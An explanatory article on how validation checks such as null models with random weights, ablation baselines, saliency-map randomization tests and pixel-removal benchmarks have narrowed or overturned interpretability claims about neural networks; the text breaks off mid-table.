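# Interpretability claims revised or overturned by validation checks

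## What an interpretability claim says and how it can be checked

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers report, for instance, that an image classifier relied on a dog's ears, that a language model stores a fact about the Colosseum in a certain layer, or that a few dozen of its parts together carry out some task. Some of these empirical claims have turned out to be wrong, or broader than the evidence allowed. A *validation check* is an experiment whose result could show that an interpretability claim, or the evidence for it, is wrong.

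### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data, and the weights stay fixed after that. The intermediate numbers that the calculation produces for a particular input are called *activations*, and they differ from input to input. The calculation proceeds in *layers*, each using the activations from the layer before.

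Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the token's list instead of overwriting it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the list at any layer therefore equals the token's initial numbers plus everything that earlier heads and blocks have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Because the contributions add up, it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

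A *randomly initialized* network has every head and block in place but has not been trained. Its weights are random numbers at a sensible scale, but two different sentences still produce two different sets of activations.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, a researcher can replace its activation with another value and watch how the output changes. This is called *ablation*, and the replacement value is hard to choose.

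Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose a tiny model chooses between "Rome" and "Paris" by adding the outputs of two components, A and B, and answers "Rome" when the sum is positive. (The numbers are invented.) A outputs 7 for the Colosseum and 1 for the Louvre. B outputs −3 for both. The Colosseum prompt therefore scores 4 and the Louvre prompt −2, and the model gets both right. Here is the Colosseum score after each possible replacement:

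| Replacement value | Score after replacing A | Score after replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 4 | 4 |
| Zero | −3 | 7 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 1 | 4 |
| Value from the Louvre run | −2 | 4 |

*Zero ablation* makes B look important because the score moves by 3, even though B carries no information about which landmark is in the prompt. As Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, inserting zeros can push a model well outside the activations it normally produces. *Mean ablation* and *resampling ablation* (taking the value from another input) stay closer to normal and remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. That suits a narrow question, but it can miss other things a component does. For example, B might be the component that keeps the answer a city at all, and neither method would reveal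 this on these two prompts.

Mean and resampling ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two methods: mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling ablation averages the effects of many different replacements. In the toy model, mean ablation of A leaves a score of 1, so the model still answers "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt every time. If the replacement for A is drawn at random from either prompt, the average score is again 1, but half the answers are now "Paris". A researcher who counts correct answers would report no damage from mean ablation and heavy damage from resampling ablation.

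The last row of the table is also an example of *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Putting A's Louvre value into the Colosseum run lowers the score by 6 and breaks the right answer, so A is necessary on these prompts. Putting A's Colosseum value into the Louvre run raises the score from −2 to 4 and makes the model answer "Rome", so A is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two experiments are not equivalent. If a behaviour needs two components at once, breaking either one disrupts it, but restoring only one has no effect. The reverse is true if either component is enough by itself, since restoring one then works but breaking one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of the experiments can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

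### Four kinds of claim

The weakest interpretability claim is that certain parts of the input, such as particular pixels or words, influenced the output. Saliency maps, which score each part of an input, make this claim. Supporting it requires showing that changing the highlighted part changes what the model does. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine a label from the features that affect the model's prediction. A saliency map should be judged only by the second kind. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, the correct map highlights the water.

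A researcher may instead claim that a layer contains certain information. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to read that information from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it.

The claim that a component causes a behaviour needs an intervention such as ablation or patching, and the evidence supports it only for the prompts and replacement values tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot refusing harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions tested. They can't yet call the layer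 *the* refusal mechanism or expect the result to hold against new jailbreaks.

The most ambitious claim is that *this is the algorithm*. It covers what each part does, how the parts fit together, and that the model works this way and not some other way. Claims about circuits, small sets of components said to carry out a task, often come close to this. They need evidence that rules out other explanations, which is hard to get. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input is 0 or 1, two components, P and Q, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If Q is set to zero, the output still matches the input every time, so P alone looks like a perfect circuit. If P is set to zero instead, Q alone looks just as perfect. The two explanations are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. A different intervention does. If P is forced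 to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the Q-only explanation predicts 0. Forcing Q to 1 rules out the P-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both components. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which intervention will distinguish between the competing explanations.

Published papers often use wording that implies a stronger claim than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues graded 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% used language a reader could take this way, such as "encodes" for a probing result. This figure is uncertain because it depends on how the claims are graded. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading, with human oversight, and a rerun of the same model with a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. Treating phrases like "the circuit" as mere convention lowers the original figure to 47.0%.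 The study graded wording, so the underlying experiments may still be sound.

### Why a plausible picture is weak evidence

Readers can mistake an explanation that makes sense for one that has been confirmed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which human judgement measures, from its *faithfulness*, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. The paper argues that human ratings should play no part in measuring faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns tools that describe a model's internal state in words. In one of its examples, the description is that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. Readers would find this easy to believe whether or not it matches what the model computes.

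Interpretability claims are hard to check because there is seldom a known correct explanation to compare them with. Training produces the weights, and no engineer specifies the method the network ends up using. A person looking at a heat map over a photograph of a dog can compare it only with how a person would recognize a dog. If the model relied on the lawn, a faithful map would look wrong to that person, while a map that highlighted the ears would look right.

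Researchers can check an interpretability method by testing it on models built to follow a known rule. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses models built around a known decision tree, so researchers can compare a method's findings with the actual rule. Synthetic data offers similar control. Testing against a known rule is probably the cleanest test available, but a method that finds a planted rule may still fail on what an ordinary language model has learned by itself.

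### Null models

The other way to check a method is to run it where it should find nothing, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the social emotions. This result was enough to show a problem with the analysis, even without knowing how a living brain processes emotion. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

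The salmon served as a *null model*: a system that certainly lacks the structure in question, analysed by the same method for comparison. For neural networks the obvious candidate is the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out the procedure as a statistical test. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy. Randomize the weights, apply the method again, and repeat this *B* times. The *p*-value is then

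*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1),

so with 100 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The comparison can change a result substantially. The same work trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none beat the 100 random networks by this test. Other probes, on a small model called Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. There the final trained layers clearly outperformed random ones, although the model's input vectors already held much of that geography.

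The gap between trained and random networks depends on the model and the task. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested networks pretrained on brain recordings, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a diagnostic task, the pretrained network REVE scored 0.767, while its random counterparts scored 0.574. On a different task, the pretrained network BIOT scored 0.836, but its random counterpart scored 0.835. Without that comparison, BIOT's result would look stronger than REVE's.

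A null model can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) tests whether physical quantities appear in the activations of networks trained to solve equations from physics. One null shuffled each quantity's values across space and time. This destroyed the smoothness that all these quantities share, so every quantity passed. Untrained networks and networks trained on other equations were a much harder null to beat, because they also compute smooth functions.

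Ablation, like probing, needs a null model, because any perturbation of the same size at the same place might do damage. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared mean ablation with a perturbation of exactly the same size, made by shuffling the components of the original. In the smallest version of the image classifier MambaVision, the two did almost the same damage, with a difference, averaged over blocks, of between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, mean ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version, so the test can detect a difference. The two were close in MambaVision partly because each block matters little on its own. When Kousar and Zia ablated all blocks of one type together, mean ablation did far more damage than the shuffled version.

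### What a check can do to a claim

A claim is *overturned* when a check shows that it is false. Someone who had run only zero ablation on the toy model might say that B distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre, which is false because B's output is the same for both. A claim is *narrowed* when it holds in fewer cases than stated, as would happen if A determined the answer for landmarks in Rome and Paris but not for those in Cairo. A claim is *unsupported* when the evidence does not distinguish it from competing claims, though it may still be true. "P is the circuit" is unsupported until someone forces P or Q to a new value, which overturns it.

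A check that shows a method is unreliable leaves the claims based on it unsupported, but does not show that they are false. People often confuse the two. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probes for parts of speech on BERT and found that only the middle layers beat random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives passing through random layers. A high probe score alone therefore does not show that training produced what the probe detects.

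Each of the nine cases below has a stated claim, a check that could have gone against it, and a published result. A check has to be able to refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, because otherwise almost anything would pass. These conditions, and a preference for cases in which something changed, make the nine a poor basis for estimating how often interpretability claims fail. They leave out claims that passed their checks without attracting notice and claims that nobody tested, of which there may be many. In *Position*, which argues for stating the assumptions behind causal claims, Lin and Liu (2026) searched ten interpretability papers, several of them among the best known in the field, for a test that could have falsified such an assumption. They found none, and only three of the papers had even a partial substitute. Lin and Liu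 picked the papers by hand and a single person coded them, so the count is only illustrative.

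## Saliency maps that stayed the same when the weights were randomized

By 2018 developers were offering saliency maps, drawn as heat maps over a picture, for auditing image classifiers. *VisualBackProp* (2016), for example, called its method a "general tool for verifying" that a network's predictions rest on reasonable visual cues. Researchers also hoped the maps would help engineers debug models, expose hidden biases and meet legal demands for explanation.

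All of these uses assume that the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputing the map. They reported no change for Guided Backprop, a popular method known for its crisp pictures. Their check became standard, and other researchers later found faults in it.

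### Six ways to compute a map

Most image classifiers at the time were convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called *filters*, across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. The responses then go through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer produces a score for each class.

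In the table below, *S* is the score of the class being explained and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*.

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ |
| Gradient times input | *x*ᵢ · ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα, where *b* is a baseline image, usually black |
| SmoothGrad | (1/*N*) Σₙ *E*(*x* + *g*ₙ), where *E* is another method's map and each *g*ₙ is random noise |
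| Guided Backprop | The gradient, except that each ReLU passes back *R* only where *R* > 0 and the ReLU was active (*R* is the signal arriving from the layer above) |
| GradCAM | ReLU(Σₖ *c*ₖ*A*ᵏ), where *A*ᵏ is the output of filter *k* in the last convolutional layer and *c*ₖ is the average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ over all positions |

The gradient measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed very slightly, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, even though the input has raised the score from 0 to 1. The paper's method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The gradient is 1 on the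 first half of this path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the length of the path, 2, gives 1, the whole change in the score.

SmoothGrad reduces speckle by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM works on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer, so its maps are blurry. Guided GradCAM adds finer detail by multiplying the GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map, pixel by pixel.

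Guided Backprop and the ordinary gradient both work backwards from the class score to the pixels, and both block the signal at any ReLU that was inactive. Guided Backprop also blocks every negative signal, which turns a noisy map into something like a clean line drawing.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran their weight-randomization test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In the *cascading* version, they randomized the output layer, recomputed the map for the same image, then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. In the *independent* version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to show which layers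 a map depends on.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared each map made after randomizing weights with the original map in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One kept the signs of the scores, and the other used absolute values, so that strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it counted alike. The other two measures were designed for images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches, and the last measure correlates summaries of edge directions. In a calibration test that compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

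In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomizing the weights, then trained networks to predict more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. A network can do this only by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps look alike, they can't be explaining how images relate to their correct labels.

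The gradient maps changed in both tests, and the paper reports that gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps did not change on any of the networks or datasets when weights were randomized, no matter how much of the network was random. The Guided Backprop map did change visibly with shuffled labels, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backprop map is virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with a completely random network.

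GradCAM passed the randomization test, but only on the rank correlations and on how its maps looked. By structural similarity (SSIM), its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the measures disagreed. A bird was still recognizable in the maps after several stages of randomization, and the absolute-value correlation and both image measures stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply something by the image itself, so the bird is visible in the maps because it is in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this effect by multiplying an image by random numbers in place of a gradient. The outline of the image survived, especially when most of the image was black.

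The paper also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backprop and its variants. This resemblance alone proves little, since a network might rely on edges. But a map that only traces edges will still highlight the dog in a photo of a dog, so a map can easily look plausible without being faithful to the network.

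Even an ordinary gradient can look like the output of an edge detector without any training. One example is a network with one random 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel affects the output through the nine filter positions that cover it, so its gradient is the sum of the filter weights at whichever of those positions are active. In an evenly coloured region, the nine positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions are active and others are not, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map.

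### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already analyzed Guided Backprop in random networks in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with a randomly weighted network consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, and proved that with enough filters the Guided Backprop map approximates the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

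A small patch of the image is a vector, and the random filters are vectors pointing in every direction. The ReLU is active only for filters that point roughly the same way as the patch. The ordinary gradient adds up these active filters with random positive and negative output weights, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided Backprop drops the filters with negative weights and adds up the rest. The components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the sum points in the same direction as the patch. Doing this for every patch redraws the image.

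The redrawing works well with a moderate number of filters because each one covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters with 27 weights each (3 × 3 pixels in three colours) give an accurate copy. When they instead used a network with every hidden unit connected to the whole image, even 70,000 units did not match the picture that a convolutional network produced with 64 filters.

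A trained network's filters no longer point in every direction, so some patches activate nothing and drop out of the map. In VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, the map from the network with random weights reproduced every detail of a photograph of a cat, while the map from the trained network left out much of the background. Training therefore affects the map, and Adebayo and colleagues overstated their result when they called some methods independent of the model's weights.

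The Guided Backprop map still did not depend on the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 images, and the gradient maps for the two classes differed far more than the Guided Backprop maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same, so it can't explain why the network classified the two images differently.

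### Absolute values and black pixels

The first objection to the randomization test came before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had appeared. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and two co-authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. In a short reply, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, attributed this result to two choices in the analysis.

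Two methodological choices raised the correlation between the trained and randomized maps. The first was taking absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero. The second concerned black pixels, which integrated gradients with a black baseline scores as exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly found that two unrelated random maps have a correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions.

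When they counted only the pixels that were not black, the absolute-value correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They then multiplied the images by random numbers, with no network involved, and got an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining similarity was therefore about as high as the image alone would produce. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated their measure by comparing a map with pure noise, which gives a similarity of zero. Zero is the wrong baseline for a method that multiplies its scores by the image.

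Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy. They also agreed that visualizations need more work, since people look at the picture, not the correlation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reported results both with and without signs. Its results for integrated gradients differed between the two, and this finding replaced the workshop paper's broader claim.

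In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) from integrated gradients. The resulting maps of an Inception network looked random from the third stage of cascading randomization onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the full method. However, removing the factor loses one of the method's main attractions, which is that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

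To run the test on text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews and then randomized its layers. The saliency maps soon became unrelated to the originals, whether or not the scores were multiplied by the input. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and the word's importance is the sum of their scores. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in that sum, and the list, unlike a photograph, has no visible outline to preserve. A method that fails this test on photographs may therefore still pass it on text.

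### Tasks that make the right answer look like the wrong one

If a digit is the only thing in an image, a correct map highlights the digit. The map from a network with random weights may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the image to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the similarity of the two maps then reflects the task and may have nothing to do with the method.

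They describe this as confounding. The task determines both how the trained network turns out and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the task, they average over different tasks *t* that the image could have come from:

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [*E*(*x*; trained on *t*) − *E*(*x*; random)] · Pr(*t* given *x*).

Here *E* is the saliency map, and a method is insensitive to the network only if this difference is close to zero. The 2018 test amounts to using a single ordinary task.

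Their simplest new task was to decide whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. A complete digit could be an input to either this task or ordinary digit recognition. The Guided Backprop map was close to a random network's on the ordinary task but clearly different on the new one. In another experiment, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy on new pairs. Its Guided Backprop map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one trained on ordinary ImageNet highlighted both.

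These results show that Guided Backprop can depend on the trained weights, at least in the examples the paper shows. They don't contradict Nie and colleagues. A network whose task doesn't require recognizing baboons can learn filters that don't respond to them, and Guided Backprop will then leave the baboon out of its map. A test of class sensitivity would need a network that recognizes both objects, and a separate map for each. Yona and Greenfeld did not run that test. They concluded that the randomization test, done carefully, may be too weak to tell methods apart, because both the gradient and Guided Backprop pass it.

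In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found that the results also depend on the network. They scored maps by eye on 15 detections, giving higher scores to maps that changed more in the expected ways when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored highest on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs for Guided Backprop to modify, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient.

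### Noise gets the best score

By this time researchers were also using the test to rank methods, on the assumption that a bigger change under randomization means a better explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this assumption is wrong. The main part of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the result is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are naturally noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

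Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing from the top down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. Anything those layers don't detect can't affect the layers above. If they don't respond to a smooth lake surface, for example, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. By the paper's theorem, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

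In some networks, randomizing one layer has little effect on the output. ResNets, for example, have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. Since the network was still doing much the same thing, a faithful saliency map should have changed little.

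They then compared the methods with a different check. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomization. This is weaker support for Guided Backprop than it seems, because blurring removes edges, and a map that copies the edges of the main object could do well on this measure without being specific to any class. The next section covers other problems with checks that alter the image.

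### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, *Smooth MPRT*, randomizes from the bottom layer up and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradient-based methods did worse under it, and Guided Backprop was barely affected. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

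*Efficient MPRT* drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy ξ = −Σ *p* log *p* from the share *p* of scores in each bin, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is random:

*q* = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

This measure is based on the idea that a random network should produce a more disordered map. Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on it. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a fake method that assigns random scores. This control ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but not always last. In some settings, SmoothGrad, GradCAM or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly below it.

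The team also scored the reliability of the three tests from 0 to 1, based on whether their results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and never scored highest. Efficient MPRT ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and Smooth MPRT from 0.53 to 0.69. The new versions are only slightly better, and some of the differences are within the margin of error.

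### What survives, and how researchers use the test now

The critics accept that an explanation of a network should change when the network's behaviour does. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Even then, the result for Guided Backprop is hard to interpret. It passed, as did every other method Hedström and colleagues tested, because all of them changed to some degree, but nobody has established how large a change should count.

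Guided Backprop's map barely changes with the class being explained. This is the stronger evidence against the method because it doesn't depend on SSIM, absolute values or the order in which layers are randomized. It overturns the claim that Guided Backprop shows why a convolutional network such as VGG-16 chose one class over another. The claim that integrated gradients ignores the weights now applies only to unsigned maps of images, where the outline comes from the input. Gradients and GradCAM passed the randomization test, but that doesn't show their maps are accurate, because pure noise would also pass.

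Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a stepping stone and not "a verdict on existing methods", but others have often read it as a verdict. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats that Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM are independent of the model's parameters and training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, is more careful and presents the test as the bare minimum any method should satisfy. Developers also cite passing the test as a point in favor of their new methods. *SUNY* (2023) illustrates its pass with maps of one photograph that change as the layers of VGG-16 are randomized.

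By 2025 randomization had become one check among many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected evaluation measures from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. It found no standard procedure for choosing among the measures, and many studies still relied on looking at a few examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats failed randomization tests as one of several common problems that come from assumptions built into a method, such as the choice of baseline. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions with every published map.

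## Deleting the pixels said to matter: a check that needed checking

In a check that predates weight randomization, Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of photographs and measured how much the class score fell. If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, destroying them should hurt the classifier's performance more than destroying the same number of other pixels. The check also gives each map a numerical score, so researchers have used it to rank saliency methods.

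Deleting part of an image produces an image unlike the training data, and a classifier may fail on it for that reason alone. In 2018, researchers tried to solve this by retraining the classifier on damaged images. Their results seemed to show that several popular methods for identifying important pixels were no better than picking pixels at random. Later work found that retraining causes problems of its own.

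### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the blocks by their saliency scores. They then overwrote the blocks with random noise one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. After 100 blocks, they had replaced 15.7% of the image. Their measure of quality, the *area over the perturbation curve*, is the average drop in the class score along the way:

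AOPC = ⟨ 1/(*L* + 1) · Σₖ [*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*ₖ)] ⟩.

Here *f* is the class score, *x*ₖ is the image after *k* replacements, the sum runs from 0 to *L*, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. As a control, the researchers also replaced blocks in random order.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels layer by layer, performed best on all three image collections. Gradient maps performed worst, and on SUN397 they did worse than random order. The classifier used on SUN397 had been trained on a different collection of scenes, and the paper suggests that gradients are unreliable on images unlike the training data. The same concern applies to images covered in blocks of noise, which are also unlike the training data.

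Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, kept deleting pixels until none were left. Their *deletion curve* plots the probability of the predicted class as more pixels become black, starting with the most important. The *insertion curve* starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The score is the area under each curve, and a good map should make the deletion area small and the insertion area large. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird.

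The test was designed mainly so that no human has to judge the map. Comparing the map with a box drawn around the object would penalize it for highlighting the background, even when the model did rely on the background.

RISE is also the name of the paper's saliency method, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. RISE ranked first on ImageNet photographs, with a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for GradCAM. In the 2015 test, the top-ranked method, LRP, also came from the team behind the test. RISE has a further advantage in the deletion test because both the method and the test work by hiding pixels.

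Petsiuk and colleagues knew that the replacement could mislead the classifier. If the first pixels inserted onto a plain grey canvas form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon with high confidence. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often identify what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

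### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a replacement value is uninformative only if the classifier has learned to treat it that way. Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring *t*% of pixels with the average colour.
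3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do this for *t* = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, training five classifiers each time.

The lower the new classifier's accuracy, the better the map. If the classifier can still recognize the objects, the remaining pixels must contain enough information to identify them.

To test ROAR on a problem with a known answer, the researchers generated data with 16 features, of which only four were informative:

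**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10, with the label determined by whether *z* > 0.

The vectors **a** and **d** are fixed, while *z*, *η* and *ε* are random. Only the first four entries of **a** are nonzero, so only those four features carry *z*. The worst possible ranking removes the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

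The formula shows why accuracy fell without retraining. The twelve uninformative features still carry the shared noise *η*, so a fitted model can use them to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four informative features. Removing the twelve disrupts this subtraction, but a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using only the remaining four. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features carry the label. But the original model did use the other twelve, so a faithful explanation of it would have to mention them.

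### Three popular methods lose to random pixels

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced the original classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from showing the original classifier images unlike those it was trained on, rather than from lost information.

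They then compared the saliency methods with random removal. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after removing the highest-ranked 90% of pixels and retraining. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

| How pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| At random | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
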